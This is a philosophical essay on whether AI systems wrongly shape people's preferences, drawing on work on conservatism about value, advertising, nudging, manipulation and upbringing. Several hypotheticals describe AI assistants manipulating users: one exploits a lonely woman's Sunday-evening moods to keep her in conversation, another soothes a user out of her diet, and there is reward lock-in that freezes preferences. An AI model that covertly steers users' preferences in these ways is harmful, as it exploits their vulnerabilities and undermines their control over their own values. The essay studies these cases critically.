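A ban on AI influence could protect the present self, meaning a person with the preferences she has now, however she came by them. It can't protect a self that nobody else shaped, because no adult has one. Margaret, for example, is fifty, loves choral music, votes as her parents did and gives 2% of her income to charity. Other people helped shape all of these preferences. The simplest case for protecting them is that she already has them, and that nobody should need a better reason to leave them alone.

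### Keeping what is already there

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things because they already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. In a passage quoted by Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Cohen describes someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thought this person mistreats the first statue, as if it were only a container for beauty.

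Cohen's examples included statues and his Oxford college, but the idea also applies to preferences. Suppose an AI system could replace Margaret's love of choral music overnight with a love of chamber music that would give her slightly more pleasure. Many people would feel that the replacement destroys something worth keeping, and Cohen's principle explains why.

Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of that name, expresses the bias as a condition. Let x be the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) the extra weight that x gets for existing. We should then make the replacement only if

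y − x > Δ(x)

If Margaret's love of choral music is worth 10 and the extra weight is 2, a new love would have to be worth more than 12. Cohen admitted that this makes conservatism "an expensive taste", since it means giving up value to keep valuable things.

Bader's main objection is that once we have made the replacement, it exists too, and so gains the same protection. Suppose the system ignores the rule and gives Margaret a love of chamber music worth 11. She had reason to resist this on Monday, but by Tuesday the new love has its own extra weight, so she has reason to keep it rather than restore the old one. Nebel makes a similar point by imagining that Cohen's college turns itself into a Christian record label that also hosts children's birthday parties. As long as the result has some value, Cohen's principle gives us a reason to preserve it and no reason to change it back. In the case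 of Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her values replaced overnight, the principle would protect the implanted values from the moment she woke up, which is a serious defect in a defence against machines that might work quickly.

The principle also covers only valuable things, so it doesn't protect a preference just because someone has it. It wouldn't protect a boy's hatred of his neighbours, for example. Somebody first has to judge which preferences are worth keeping.

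Other philosophers offer different explanations of Cohen's examples. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that many of them depend on features such as historical significance. Margaret's love of choral music might matter partly because she learned it from her grandmother, and an implanted taste would lack that history. Samuel Scheffler, whose view Nebel discusses, ties our reasons for keeping a valuable thing to our attachment to it. This fits a cherished faith better than a mild preference for tea, but a system that changed a person's attachments would also change what she had reason to keep. Nebel proposes that we should conserve valuable beings for whom things can go well or badly, out of concern for their good. Since Margaret is such a being but her taste in music isn't, this view justifies protecting her preferences only as part of caring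 about her.

### Testing for a bias towards the present

People may also favour their present preferences simply because they are used to them. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) cite an experiment in which students were randomly given either a decorated mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. About half should have preferred the other gift, but roughly 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may just have grown fond of their gifts, which needn't be irrational. They are concerned with people who judge an outcome better because it is the current one.

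Bostrom and Ord suggest a test for anyone who thinks that changing some quantity would have bad consequences. She should consider changing it in the opposite direction. If she thinks that would also be bad, she should explain why the current level is better than those on either side of it. For most quantities, most levels are worse than some nearby level, so without an explanation we have reason to suspect bias.

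Suppose an AI assistant could gradually make Margaret more generous, so that she gave 3% of her income instead of 2%. She thinks this change would be bad, but she also thinks giving only 1% would be bad. She might cite the cost of the transition, since she has planned her mortgage around her current giving, or the risk that the assistant would alter something else by mistake. Bostrom and Ord accept both kinds of answer when the costs or risks are large enough. They also consider the answer that evolution has already found the best level, which may work for the size of the human heart but hardly for donations to charity.

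Their second test, the double reversal test, accounts for such costs and risks. Suppose Margaret starts taking a medicine that would make her less generous and reduce her giving to 1%. Training with the assistant would permanently raise her generosity enough to keep her giving at 2%, and she thinks the training is worth doing. Years later she stops taking the medicine, and her giving is about to rise to 3%. If it would be absurd for her to make herself less generous then, it is hard to see why reaching 3% would have been so bad in the first place.

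Preferences are harder to test in this way than intelligence, which was Bostrom and Ord's main example. We can judge whether more intelligence would be good using values that the change doesn't affect. But if Margaret believes that 2% is the right amount to give, she will think 1% too little and 3% too much. These answers may show only that she prefers 2%. The test is more useful when she can check her preference against other values. If she gives because donations save lives, she may find that this reason supports giving 3%.

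Nebel (2015) argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that a bias towards the status quo is sometimes fully rational. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job still has reason to regret the loss, even if the new family is just as good. If Cohen is right, someone can likewise object to a change in either direction because both would destroy something valuable that exists. Nebel adds that other reasons may outweigh this one. This reason seems strongest for preferences that tie a person to particular people. For example, a mother can refuse a pill that would change how much she loves her daughter without first showing that she loves her exactly the optimal amount.

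Bostrom and Ord also restrict their tests to consequences, and leave open whether some ways of achieving a good result are wrong. Beth's new values might have excellent consequences for philosophy, but this wouldn't excuse the dean. And a person can pass the test by accepting change in the other direction. In their example, someone who opposes giving parents more influence over their children's traits passes if he thinks they should have less. Many people who oppose more AI influence could likewise say that AI systems should have less than they already do.

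### How steady are present preferences?

Protecting Margaret's present preferences also assumes that she has a definite set of them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how stable people's moral preferences are over up to two weeks. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including number of dependent children, years of life gained from the transplant, and drinking before diagnosis. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of them came up twice in every session, with the order shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, the researchers analysed only the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

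When participants saw the same pair repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, with higher rates for pairs that involved more trade-offs. Their choices were far from random, since someone answering at random would have a rate close to 50%.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a correlation of −0.12), suggesting that some people changed how they weighed the patients' features. This matters for AI systems that learn from a person's choices. The researchers trained a separate model on each participant, and the average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or been tired,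 and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

These were laypeople making hypothetical decisions, and those who kept coming back may have been steadier than those who dropped out. Wavering between two patients doesn't mean that someone's deeper values waver too. A participant may always care most about years of life and still hesitate when the other features balance out. Margaret's love of choral music is probably much steadier than her opinion about which of two strangers should get a kidney. But if her answer changed between Monday and Thursday, a system instructed to preserve all her present preferences would have to decide which answer was her real preference.

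### Is there a true self underneath?

Most of us think some of a person's preferences matter more than others. Margaret could switch from tea to coffee without anyone minding, but her friends would be alarmed if she stopped caring about honesty, because they think of honesty as part of who she really is. A ban might therefore protect a true self and allow changes to everything else.

But people tend to find the true self in whatever they approve of. Readers of *A Christmas Carol* usually think Scrooge discovers his true nature when he becomes generous, although he has been a miser for much longer. In their first experiment, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. Their second study found the same effect and showed that it depended on the observer's own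 values. One case in this research is a Christian man who is attracted to men but believes that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals were more likely to see his true self in the attraction, and conservatives in the belief.

These results are a reason not to let a company decide which preferences belong to its users' true selves. Its staff would probably choose the preferences they liked and could describe changing the others as setting people free. But the experiments don't show that there is no true self. Football fans see fouls differently depending on which team they support, but there is usually still a fact about whether a player was tripped. The observers were also judging somebody else, so their bias is little evidence of how well Margaret knows what is central to her own life.

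Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe experiments in which adults thought a person would change more if she lost or gained moral traits, such as empathy, than if she changed in personality traits, such as shyness. Most people would probably say, then, that a system that made Margaret cruel had altered her more than one that changed her taste in music. But if they also think her true self is good, they may not think a system that made her kinder without asking her threatens it.

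### Three ways to come to love jazz

Ammann focuses on how a person's preferences change rather than which preferences they have, and illustrates this with three cases. Daniel is so bored at a jazz concert that he falls asleep for part of it, but he suspects he is missing something his friend can hear. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender system supplies a stream of videos about it. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about jazz.

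All three end up loving jazz, so the result can't explain what is wrong with Elsa's change. The involvement of other people can't explain it either, since Daniel's friend influenced him. Ammann suggests that a change of values is legitimate to the extent that the person determines the process herself and can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel chose to go to each concert and could have stopped at any point. Elsa may have gone to the first meeting freely, but the cult then used her psychological weaknesses to undermine her control.

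By contrast, Ammann concludes that the change in Finley is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley never set out to understand jazz, the company designed its recommender system largely to make money, and such systems can encourage compulsive watching. But Finley could still close the app, and nobody used drugs or coercion.

She calls her account provisional and says that self-determination doesn't settle every case and that legitimacy may come in degrees. She also wants to test it against parenting and education, where it runs into difficulty. A four-year-old doesn't determine her own upbringing and can't stop it. The girl whose mother forced her to practise the piano fought the process for years, so her later love of music seems to have formed illegitimately, though few people would want to take it away from her.

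Sometimes people also have good reason to give up the ability to stop. Someone crossing a hanging bridge may be safer if she can't turn back halfway, and a smoker may ask a clinic not to let her out until the worst of the craving has passed. Ammann takes such cases seriously and accepts that her standard will rule out some good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people had a way to back out. But she thinks having no such standard would risk much worse outcomes.

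A harder problem is that somebody else could plan the start of a process that the person then controls. If Daniel's friend had been an AI assistant that calculated which remark would make him curious about jazz, he would still have chosen every concert himself. Whether the change was fully his own would depend on how much the remark mattered, and Ammann's criterion provides no way to measure that.

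### Should the earlier or the later self decide?

Asking Daniel whether the change was good for him wouldn't settle the question, because he couldn't hear what is good about jazz before, and he hears it now only because he has changed.

L. A. Paul made this problem well known in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She discusses experiences, such as having a first child, that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her most vivid example is becoming a vampire. People who have done it say it is wonderful, but they judge it by a vampire's tastes. Someone who is still deciding may find it disgusting. If she uses her present values, she may reject a life she would come to love, but if she uses her future ones, she assumes the change she is deciding about.

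Callard is more optimistic that people can reason their way into a new value. She calls an aspiring person's reasons proleptic, because they rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Daniel has a proleptic reason for going back to hear more jazz, which explains how his change can be rational while it is happening. But a proleptic reason doesn't guarantee that the value he is moving towards is good, since Elsa might also have joined the cult because she dimly sensed something good in its teaching.

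Nebel discusses the philosopher Dale Dorsey's example of Erin, who wanted to be a great dancer and trained for years but kept failing. She took up painting instead and deliberately changed her preferences to spare herself regret. She is now a great painter and prefers this life to a dancer's. Dorsey denies that this preference makes painting the better life for her, because she came to prefer it only when it was the life she was likely to have.

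Nebel is less willing to set her present outlook aside. He asks whether he would be better off as a great basketball player than as a decent philosopher, and doubts that the answer should ignore his love of philosophy and his lack of athletic ambition. But he points out that a preference can be good to have without being a preference for something good. Erin may be happier for preferring painting even if a life of dancing would have been better. Similarly, Alice, whose assistant soothed her out of her diet, may feel better for no longer wanting to eat well, but this doesn't make what she eats any healthier.

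Designers of personalised AI advisers face the same choice. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines an aspiring vegetarian who asks her adviser whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The adviser reminds her of her aspiration, and she replies that it isn't hers. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may still believe in vegetarianism and be making excuses because the food smells good. The adviser will miss real changes if it always holds her to her starting values, but it will help her deceive herself if it always follows her latest statement.

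Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. By default, the adviser would support the values the user endorses on reflection, and it would ask for more justification when a change was sudden, large and poorly explained. But Lang acknowledges that considered values can be wrong. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, and an adviser that supported Huck's considered judgment would have told him to turn Jim in. Lang therefore wants the default to be open to challenge. The arrangement would still give the adviser some power over the user, since people who have to defend every change of mind to a machine may change their minds less often.

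### The wrong of keeping someone as she is

It is hard to say who should judge people's preferences. But if AI systems kept everyone's preferences as they are, to be safe, they would give lasting authority to whoever influenced each person first, including some who may have been serving their own interests. In the Indian villages before cable television arrived, such a policy would have preserved many women's belief that a husband may beat his wife for going out without telling him.

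Ammann argues that blocking legitimate changes of value can itself be a moral harm. A society that systematically stopped its members from pursuing new interests would be authoritarian, even if it satisfied all their existing wishes. She also draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought people should protect their freedom to change their minds because they have so often been wrong about what is good. Kymlicka says that none of a person's ends is beyond re-examination, but that would be little use to a believer whose surroundings never gave her an occasion to re-examine her own.

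A system could restrict people in this way without anyone intending it. Ammann builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which people express a value as a simple measure and then stop noticing whatever the measure leaves out. A student who cares about learning may start to care only about her grades, and so lose the curiosity that might have led her to notice what was missing. Ammann thinks AI systems could spread and strengthen this effect. She imagines George, who asks his AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it bases its suggestions on the values he already seems to have, he will probably like them, but he is less likely to find something that would change his values.

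This argument is about what might happen, and it includes no measurements of the effect's size. George still has friends and may walk past a pottery class on his way home. A designer could also make the assistant sometimes suggest unfamiliar things. The danger grows with the share of his choices that George makes with the assistant.

Freezing someone's preferences is different from declining to shape them. A colleague who never discusses politics with Margaret leaves her free to change her vote after an argument with her daughter. A system that selected all her news to suit her current views would make that change less likely. A system rewarded for satisfying her original preferences might earn more reward by preventing them from changing, a problem known as reward lock-in. So a rule requiring AI systems to preserve present preferences could require the interference that a ban on shaping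 preferences is supposed to prevent.

A ban that protected Margaret's ability to revise her preferences would allow AI systems to do much more. An assistant could play her chamber music or tell her what another 1% of her income would do for a malaria charity, as long as she could examine its reasons, disagree with them and end the conversation. She might listen to all of it and carry on as before.

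## Does being shaped anyway make further shaping harmless?

Other people have helped shape Margaret's taste in music, her vote and her generosity, so it may seem odd to object when an AI system influences her too. In disputes about advertising, nudges and courtship, economists and philosophers have argued since at least the 1950s over versions of the claim that one more influence does no wrong because everyone is already shaped by others.

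### Advertising and the taste for Jane Austen

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) questioned the usual reason for producing more consumer goods in rich countries, which was that people want them. He argued that in a rich society, production increasingly creates the wants it goes on to satisfy, and he called this the dependence effect. It happens passively when people see what their neighbours have bought, and actively when firms advertise. Galbraith imagined a man whom demons filled each morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots. It would make sense to help him get these goods, but if he had cultivated the demons himself, and every purchase stirred them up further, he might do better with fewer demons.

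Galbraith objected both that such wants are not "original with" the person who has them and that the people who satisfy them also created them.

Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that other people create most of our wants but denied that this makes those wants unimportant. He thought that only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, and that people learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. If learned wants don't matter, he argued, then hardly anything in civilisation does. He admitted that his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope didn't originate with him. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, and schools try to give children a taste for literature, but few people would call literature worthless because it creates the want it satisfies.

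This refutes the complaint about originality, and it shows that we can't condemn a want just because the production that satisfies it also created it. It doesn't show that every way of creating a want is acceptable, and Hayek didn't say so. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want. He thought no producer could, because rivals make other offers and people influence each other by example far more than any one firm does. His defence of advertising therefore depends on consumers having many competing influences, and it wouldn't cover a producer who could overpower the others.

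Hayek also said little about cases between determining a want and merely contributing to it. A firm that persuades a third of its audience to want something hasn't determined anyone's wants in his sense, but it has a good deal of power. Galbraith's main evidence of this power was how much firms spend on advertising, which a later edition of his book puts at about $110 billion in America in 1987. This suggests that firms expect advertising to be profitable, but a soap company may advertise only to take customers from another soap company. Galbraith also thought that a hungry man can't be persuaded about what he needs, whereas Hayek remembered Europeans who went short of food to keep up a respectable appearance.

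### Working through desires the buyer already has

Robert Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, built on Hayek's point to defend advertisers against the charge that they violate people's autonomy. He imagines seeing a commercial for Grecian Formula 16, which colours grey hair, and suddenly wanting to be young again. The commercial caused this desire, but he counts it as his own under Frankfurt's test because he is content to have it. He thinks the same is true of most desires that come from advertising, since he often buys the same products again without regret.

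Arrington then asks whether advertisers control their customers. On his definition, one person controls another's behaviour if and only if three conditions hold:

1. The controller intends the other person to act in a certain way.
2. This intention is effective in bringing the act about.
3. The controller intends to ensure that all the necessary conditions of the act are satisfied.

A brainwasher meets the third condition, but a good teacher doesn't, because what her students learn also depends on their own interests. Arrington thinks advertisers usually resemble the teacher. They sell sports cars or lipstick to people who already want power or adventure, rather than creating those basic desires.

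Roger Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, answered with the example of an evil genius who has put electrodes in a man's brain. The genius makes the man dance a jig by forging a hidden link between dancing and his existing desire for power. The man believes he is dancing because he likes to dance. Arrington's third condition implies that the genius isn't controlling him, because the desire for power was already there. That is absurd, so the condition fails. Swindlers also rely on greed they didn't create, and this doesn't excuse what they do.

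Crisp proposes instead that people control someone when they cause her to act for reasons she couldn't accept as good. A student can keep a belief after learning that she holds it because of her education, but Crisp thinks a victim of brainwashing couldn't keep hers if she accepted a true account of where it came from. He also thinks that many people have a second-order desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. Both philosophers discuss an unsubstantiated story, still useful as a thought experiment, about a New Jersey cinema that flashed advertisements for ice cream too briefly for the audience to notice. Crisp says that customers who learned the truth would probably still crave the ice cream, but would resent the management and stop accepting the craving as their own. He adds that repeat purchases prove little, since very effective manipulation would also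 produce them.

Crisp goes too far when he condemns all advertising that links products with sex or status, since plenty of buyers can see the link and enjoy it. He also goes too far in suggesting that when people say they don't mind being manipulated, this may itself be a sign of profound manipulation, which leaves them no way to disagree with him. But he is right that hidden influence is acceptable in some settings and not in others. An audience accepts that an actor will influence its feelings through body language it doesn't consciously notice, because that is part of what it came for, but cinema-goers never agreed to the hidden ice cream messages. They can object to those messages even if their parents or friends had also influenced their tastes.

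He also asks whether you would let him make all your decisions if he could prove that this would give you more of everything you value except autonomy. He is sure you would refuse. Defenders of nudging propose something much milder, since people can always reject the planner's choice.

### If some influence is unavoidable

*Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) describes a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She has to put something first. She could arrange the food to make the customers as well off as possible, arrange it at random, try to make them obese, or give them what they would have chosen on their own. If what they choose depends on the order of the food, there may be no independent choice for her to follow, even though the last option sounds the most respectful.

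Such arrangements can have large effects. One study found that initial enrolment in a pension plan rose from 49% to 86% when employers enrolled workers automatically and let them opt out. In New Jersey, the standard car insurance policy left out the right to sue, and only about 20% of drivers paid extra for it. In Pennsylvania, the standard policy included this right at a higher price, and 75% of drivers kept it. Sunstein and Thaler point out that making everyone choose, which would avoid setting a default, is also a policy the employer picks, and that some workers would rather not have to choose. They conclude that a form of paternalism is inevitable.

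Sunstein and Thaler's argument shows that some arrangement will affect what people choose, but not that anyone has to select the arrangement in order to steer them. They define a policy as paternalistic if it attempts to influence people's choices in a way that will make them better off, and a cafeteria director who draws lots to decide the order of the food isn't attempting that. They could answer that drawing lots is silly when she knows that putting the fruit first would make schoolchildren healthier. This is a good answer, but it defends steering by its benefits, which would have to justify it even if neutral arrangements existed.

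Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied to this view in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), quoted at length in Jason Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018). They accept that shaping choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable. But they hold that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", even where the person's choices would have been just as flawed without it. They imagine a government that gets people to brush their teeth by flashing subliminal messages during television programmes. They think this may threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts. The driver still decides to put her belt on, though she has few options, while the messages reduce the viewer's control over her own deliberation.

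Hausman and Welch accept some designed influence, such as a cooling-off period after a purchase, which counteracts hasty decisions without pushing anyone towards a particular one. They also admit that people who try to persuade others with facts may succeed because of a soft smile or an air of authority. But they see a great difference between trying to convince someone and trying to take advantage of her inattention.

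This reply puts the burden of justification on the designer, who can sometimes meet it. If workers vote for automatic enrolment and can easily leave, their employer hardly imposes her will on them. In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) argues that government nudging needn't put citizens under anyone's control, provided it is transparent and democratically controlled. He adds that government nudging can restrain private companies, which already nudge people in opaque ways.

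Sunstein and Thaler's case for automatic enrolment also contains a tension. They say that most employees would prefer to join the plan if they took the time to think about it, but also that, within a reasonable range, many employees have no preference about saving independent of the default. To the extent that the second claim is true, the employer can't claim to be giving her workers what they really want. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that calling a choice flawed requires a standard of correctness. If the workers' own preferences don't supply one, the employer has to, and this gives her more power over them than she would have if she were just helping them carry out a plan they already had.

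### Courtship and consent

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that our duty not to manipulate people has little to do with autonomy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she thinks manipulators don't take away their targets' ability to choose, and usually depend on it. She also denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation, because it is pervasive in human life and often benign or even valuable. Her best-known example is the cultivation of romantic love. A man who hides his eagerness on a first date, or picks a restaurant for its candlelight, isn't giving his date a reason to love him, but few people would accuse him of attacking her autonomy.

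Others have gone further in defending such influence. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't inherently wrong, because no feature that might make it wrong, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case. He counts a host's use of non-rational means to calm a nervous guest as manipulation. Jeremiah Tillman, in *Ethical Seduction*, notes that people sometimes want someone to sweep them off their feet. But *Sexual liberalism and seduction* appeals to autonomy to argue that some seduction is presumptively immoral even when it doesn't involve force, fraud or taking advantage of someone's desperation.

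The best reply to Buss grants that the target of manipulation still makes her own choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator exploits a person's capacity to respond to reasons by making it serve his ends. A swindler's victim weighs the investment and signs the cheque herself, and the scheme works only because she does, so her choice doesn't excuse the swindler. Renzo extends this to manipulation for someone's own good, because the manipulator still imposes his end on her, even if that end is her happiness.

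Accepting some manipulation also doesn't mean accepting all of it. A woman who enjoys flirting takes part in something whose rules both people roughly know. She hasn't agreed to go out with a man who secretly read her diary to find out what to say. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which explains why tactics that are harmless between lovers might be outrageous from a doctor.

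Even if Buss is right, she doesn't help the sceptic much. She was discussing why we are sometimes obliged not to manipulate people, and she didn't deny that we are. If the reason isn't autonomy, it could be harm or disrespect, and a defender of the ban could still appeal to those.

### Are the older influences acceptable?

In all these disputes, some familiar influence, such as education or the example of one's neighbours, is the standard for what counts as acceptable. But philosophers also criticise what families and cultures do, so judging similar influences alike could mean objecting to the familiar ones too.

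In *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), Matthew Clayton argues that parents shouldn't enrol a child in a comprehensive doctrine, whether Catholicism or atheism, before she can decide for herself. The term comes from Rawls, who used it for a religious or philosophical view about how to live. Rawls thought that a state should not base its authority on such a doctrine, because citizens who reasonably disagree about religion have to live under the state's power. Clayton argues that parents have a similar kind of power, since a child doesn't choose her parents and can't leave them, and their decisions affect her whole life. He thinks they may still teach her to treat others justly, because everyone has a duty to do that.

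Clayton objects to deliberate enrolment, so Feinberg's point that parents can't avoid shaping their children doesn't refute him. Clayton allows a mother to practise her faith at home knowing that her daughter might pick it up. He would still object to enrolment if the daughter grew up able to leave the church, because her parents would have committed her to a way of life without her consent. The weak point in his argument is the distinction between living by a faith in front of a child and passing it on, since a mother who says grace at dinner every night may not know which she is doing.

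Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift defend more parental influence in *Family Values* (2014), arguing that children need a close, loving relationship with an adult who has authority over them. A father who hid his enthusiasms to avoid influencing his son would be a poor companion, and the boy would hardly know him. So parents may share their religion or their love of cricket with their children as part of their life together. But Brighouse and Swift also hold that children have an interest in becoming autonomous, and they reject a general parental right to mould a child's values. The closeness of the family would not justify parents in cutting their son off from every other way of life.

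This view is more plausible than Clayton's, because it explains why sharing a way of life can be good for a child without permitting indoctrination. It also makes the permission hard to extend to others. The father may influence his son because of what their relationship gives the boy, and a cereal company has no such relationship with him. Anand Vaidya, in *Advertising, Marketing, and the Consumer*, notes that many people think it wrong for companies to target children, for example by advertising unhealthy snacks during children's programmes. These people can consistently let the boy's father teach him to love chocolate cake.

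Clare Chambers applies a more general test to culture in *Sex, Culture, and Justice* (2008). She argues that choice doesn't make an outcome just if there is identifiable social pressure on a group to make that choice and those who make it are disadvantaged compared with those who choose differently. For instance, a woman may have breast implants because the people around her prize a certain figure. She takes on the cost and risks of surgery, which men can avoid without losing approval. Chambers needn't think her irrational, because the operation may be a sensible response to the norms she lives with. Chambers locates the injustice in the norms and the practice, and would let the state prohibit some seriously harmful practices of this kind.

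Both factors matter. Parents press children hard to brush their teeth, but the children benefit. A woman who takes up mountaineering against everyone's advice accepts a serious risk, but nobody pressed her into it. Chambers needs a standard of disadvantage that doesn't depend only on what the chooser thinks, since the woman with implants may be delighted with them. This standard is the most contestable part of the test, but without it a norm could escape criticism if the people it harmed came to accept it under its influence.

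Alice's assistant would probably fail Chambers's test if gentle soothing counts as pressure, because it moved her towards a diet that is bad for her. A fast-food company whose advertising did the same would fail too, and it couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that its influence came first. But the test can't be the only standard for influence. If Beth's implanted life as a tireless philosopher is just as good as her old one, then by this test her dean did her no injustice, although he rewrote her values while she slept. Chambers designed the test to judge social norms, and it doesn't cover every wrong one person can do to another.

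The sceptic could say that any principle that condemns what most parents do must be mistaken. This has some force against Clayton, but people often tolerate a wrong because stopping it would be worse. A state could stop parents from raising their children in a religion only by watching them at home and perhaps taking some children away. Restricting what a company builds into its product requires nothing of the kind. So the freedom we give families doesn't show that everything they do with it is harmless, and a company can't claim the same freedom just because families have it.

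## What could separate AI influence from that of family, culture and media?

Suppose Nora, a thirty-year-old who was never religious, comes to want to join a convent. Her mother may have caused the change by praying with her every evening and telling her how proud she would be. Nora may have moved to a small town where nearly everyone goes to church and people admire nuns. She may have watched a religious television channel on which women describe their vocations between appeals for donations. Or her AI assistant may have caused the change. Its makers reward it for keeping her in conversation, and it has learned that on Sunday evenings, when she is lonely, she talks longest about prayer.

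The sceptic says that no morally relevant difference separates the assistant from the mother, the town and the channel. To refute this, someone would have to identify a morally relevant feature that the assistant has and the other three lack. The table shows roughly which of the four have each proposed feature in a typical case, but not whether the feature matters morally, which requires argument.

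| Proposed difference | Mother | Small town | Television channel | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers her towards a target | Usually | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Works in ways she can't see | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes | Often |
| Fits her particular weaknesses | Yes | Hardly | No | Yes |
| Reaches millions from one source | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Serves someone else's interests | Partly | Partly | Largely | Partly or largely |
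| Is hard to leave, or drowns out rivals | In childhood | Often | No | Only if she relies on it heavily |
| Has nothing to lose in the relationship | No | Partly | Largely | Yes |

Every feature of the assistant appears somewhere else in the table, so a defender of the ban can't win just by naming one.

### Does anyone have to intend it?

One obvious complaint is that somebody set out to change Nora. Two well-known accounts of manipulation require this kind of state of mind. Robert Noggle argues that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of standards the manipulator accepts. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice, which can involve steering other people too much or towards the wrong ends.

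Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that such accounts fit people much better than they fit algorithms. He imagines a social media site called Sharely, which shows a woman photos of her friends at parties one evening until she feels dissatisfied with her own life. Then it shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two. In a variation, her friend Brandon happens to invite her to the concert at the same moment. She may decide just as badly, but Brandon hasn't manipulated her, because he didn't know about her mood.

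If intention makes the difference, then Sharely, its employees or its algorithm must have intended the effect. Philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions, and a company controls its public statements so carefully that they are poor evidence of what it intends. Each employee may honestly deny having foreseen the effect. Whether an algorithm can intend anything is even more controversial.

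Jessica Pepp and colleagues proposed a test for manipulation that doesn't refer to anyone's mind. An influence is manipulative only if its tendency to have that effect partly explains why it happens. Brandon would have sent his message anyway, whereas the advertisement appeared because people in that mood click on it. Graff thinks the test is roughly right but hard to apply, because people usually can't explain the output of a complex neural network. That objection seems too strong. We can know that a company trained its system to get clicks, and that this explains the general pattern of the system's output, without being able to explain each item.

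But the test doesn't separate the assistant from the mother or the channel, since both choose what to say because of its effect. Even some of the town's customs may have survived because they keep people in the church.

The intentions behind an influence change how people judge the person influenced. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw told 78 people in the United States about industrial workers who ran short of food, raided a village and killed innocent people. Some read that the government had destroyed food stores to provoke the raid, and others that it had done so by accident. The workers faced the same shortage in both versions and knew nothing of any plan. Yet participants blamed the workers less when the government had planned the raid, with an average rating of 4.35, compared with 5.32 when the destruction was accidental.

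In a second experiment, with 334 people, the government always planned a raid, but in one version the workers attacked a different village from the one it had planned. Participants blamed the workers slightly more in that version (4.27 against 3.89), although the government had done the same things in both. This seems to be because people see an act that matches someone's plan as something the planner made happen. In a further experiment, participants were more inclined to say that the government had caused the workers to attack when it had planned the attack, and this statistically accounted for part of the drop in the workers' blame. Phillips and Shaw also found that the workers' share of blame didn't fall simply because the government's rose.

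These experiments measured how people assign blame for killing. They did not test whether people regard a new preference as someone's own, or establish how people should judge. Some philosophers think the manipulator's intention is irrelevant to the workers' responsibility, because the workers' situation was the same either way. If the pattern extends to preferences, people will tend to think Nora had more control when an algorithm without a plan influenced her through her loneliness than when her mother did so deliberately. This would be a reason to distrust both the feeling that AI influence is milder and the feeling that a plan is decisive.

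### Can she see what is moving her?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, treat hiddenness as central to manipulation. In their view, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting her vulnerabilities. Most social influences don't feel like manipulation, they argue, because we can usually understand them and take them into account. Nora can recognize that she is drawn to the convent partly because her mother would be pleased, and discount the attraction accordingly. If the assistant has also learned to raise the subject on Sunday evenings, and she has no idea that this is happening, she can't make the same allowance for its influence.

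Susser and colleagues think that information technology suits this kind of influence unusually well. It collects detailed evidence of people's weaknesses and adjusts what they see in real time, and users stop noticing a familiar app much as a driver stops noticing the windscreen. They also think the influence does harm even when it makes someone better off. A man who has fought a bad habit all his life and finds one morning that it has gone would be glad, but he wouldn't understand what had happened to him. They accept that a benefit such as saving a life could sometimes outweigh this harm.

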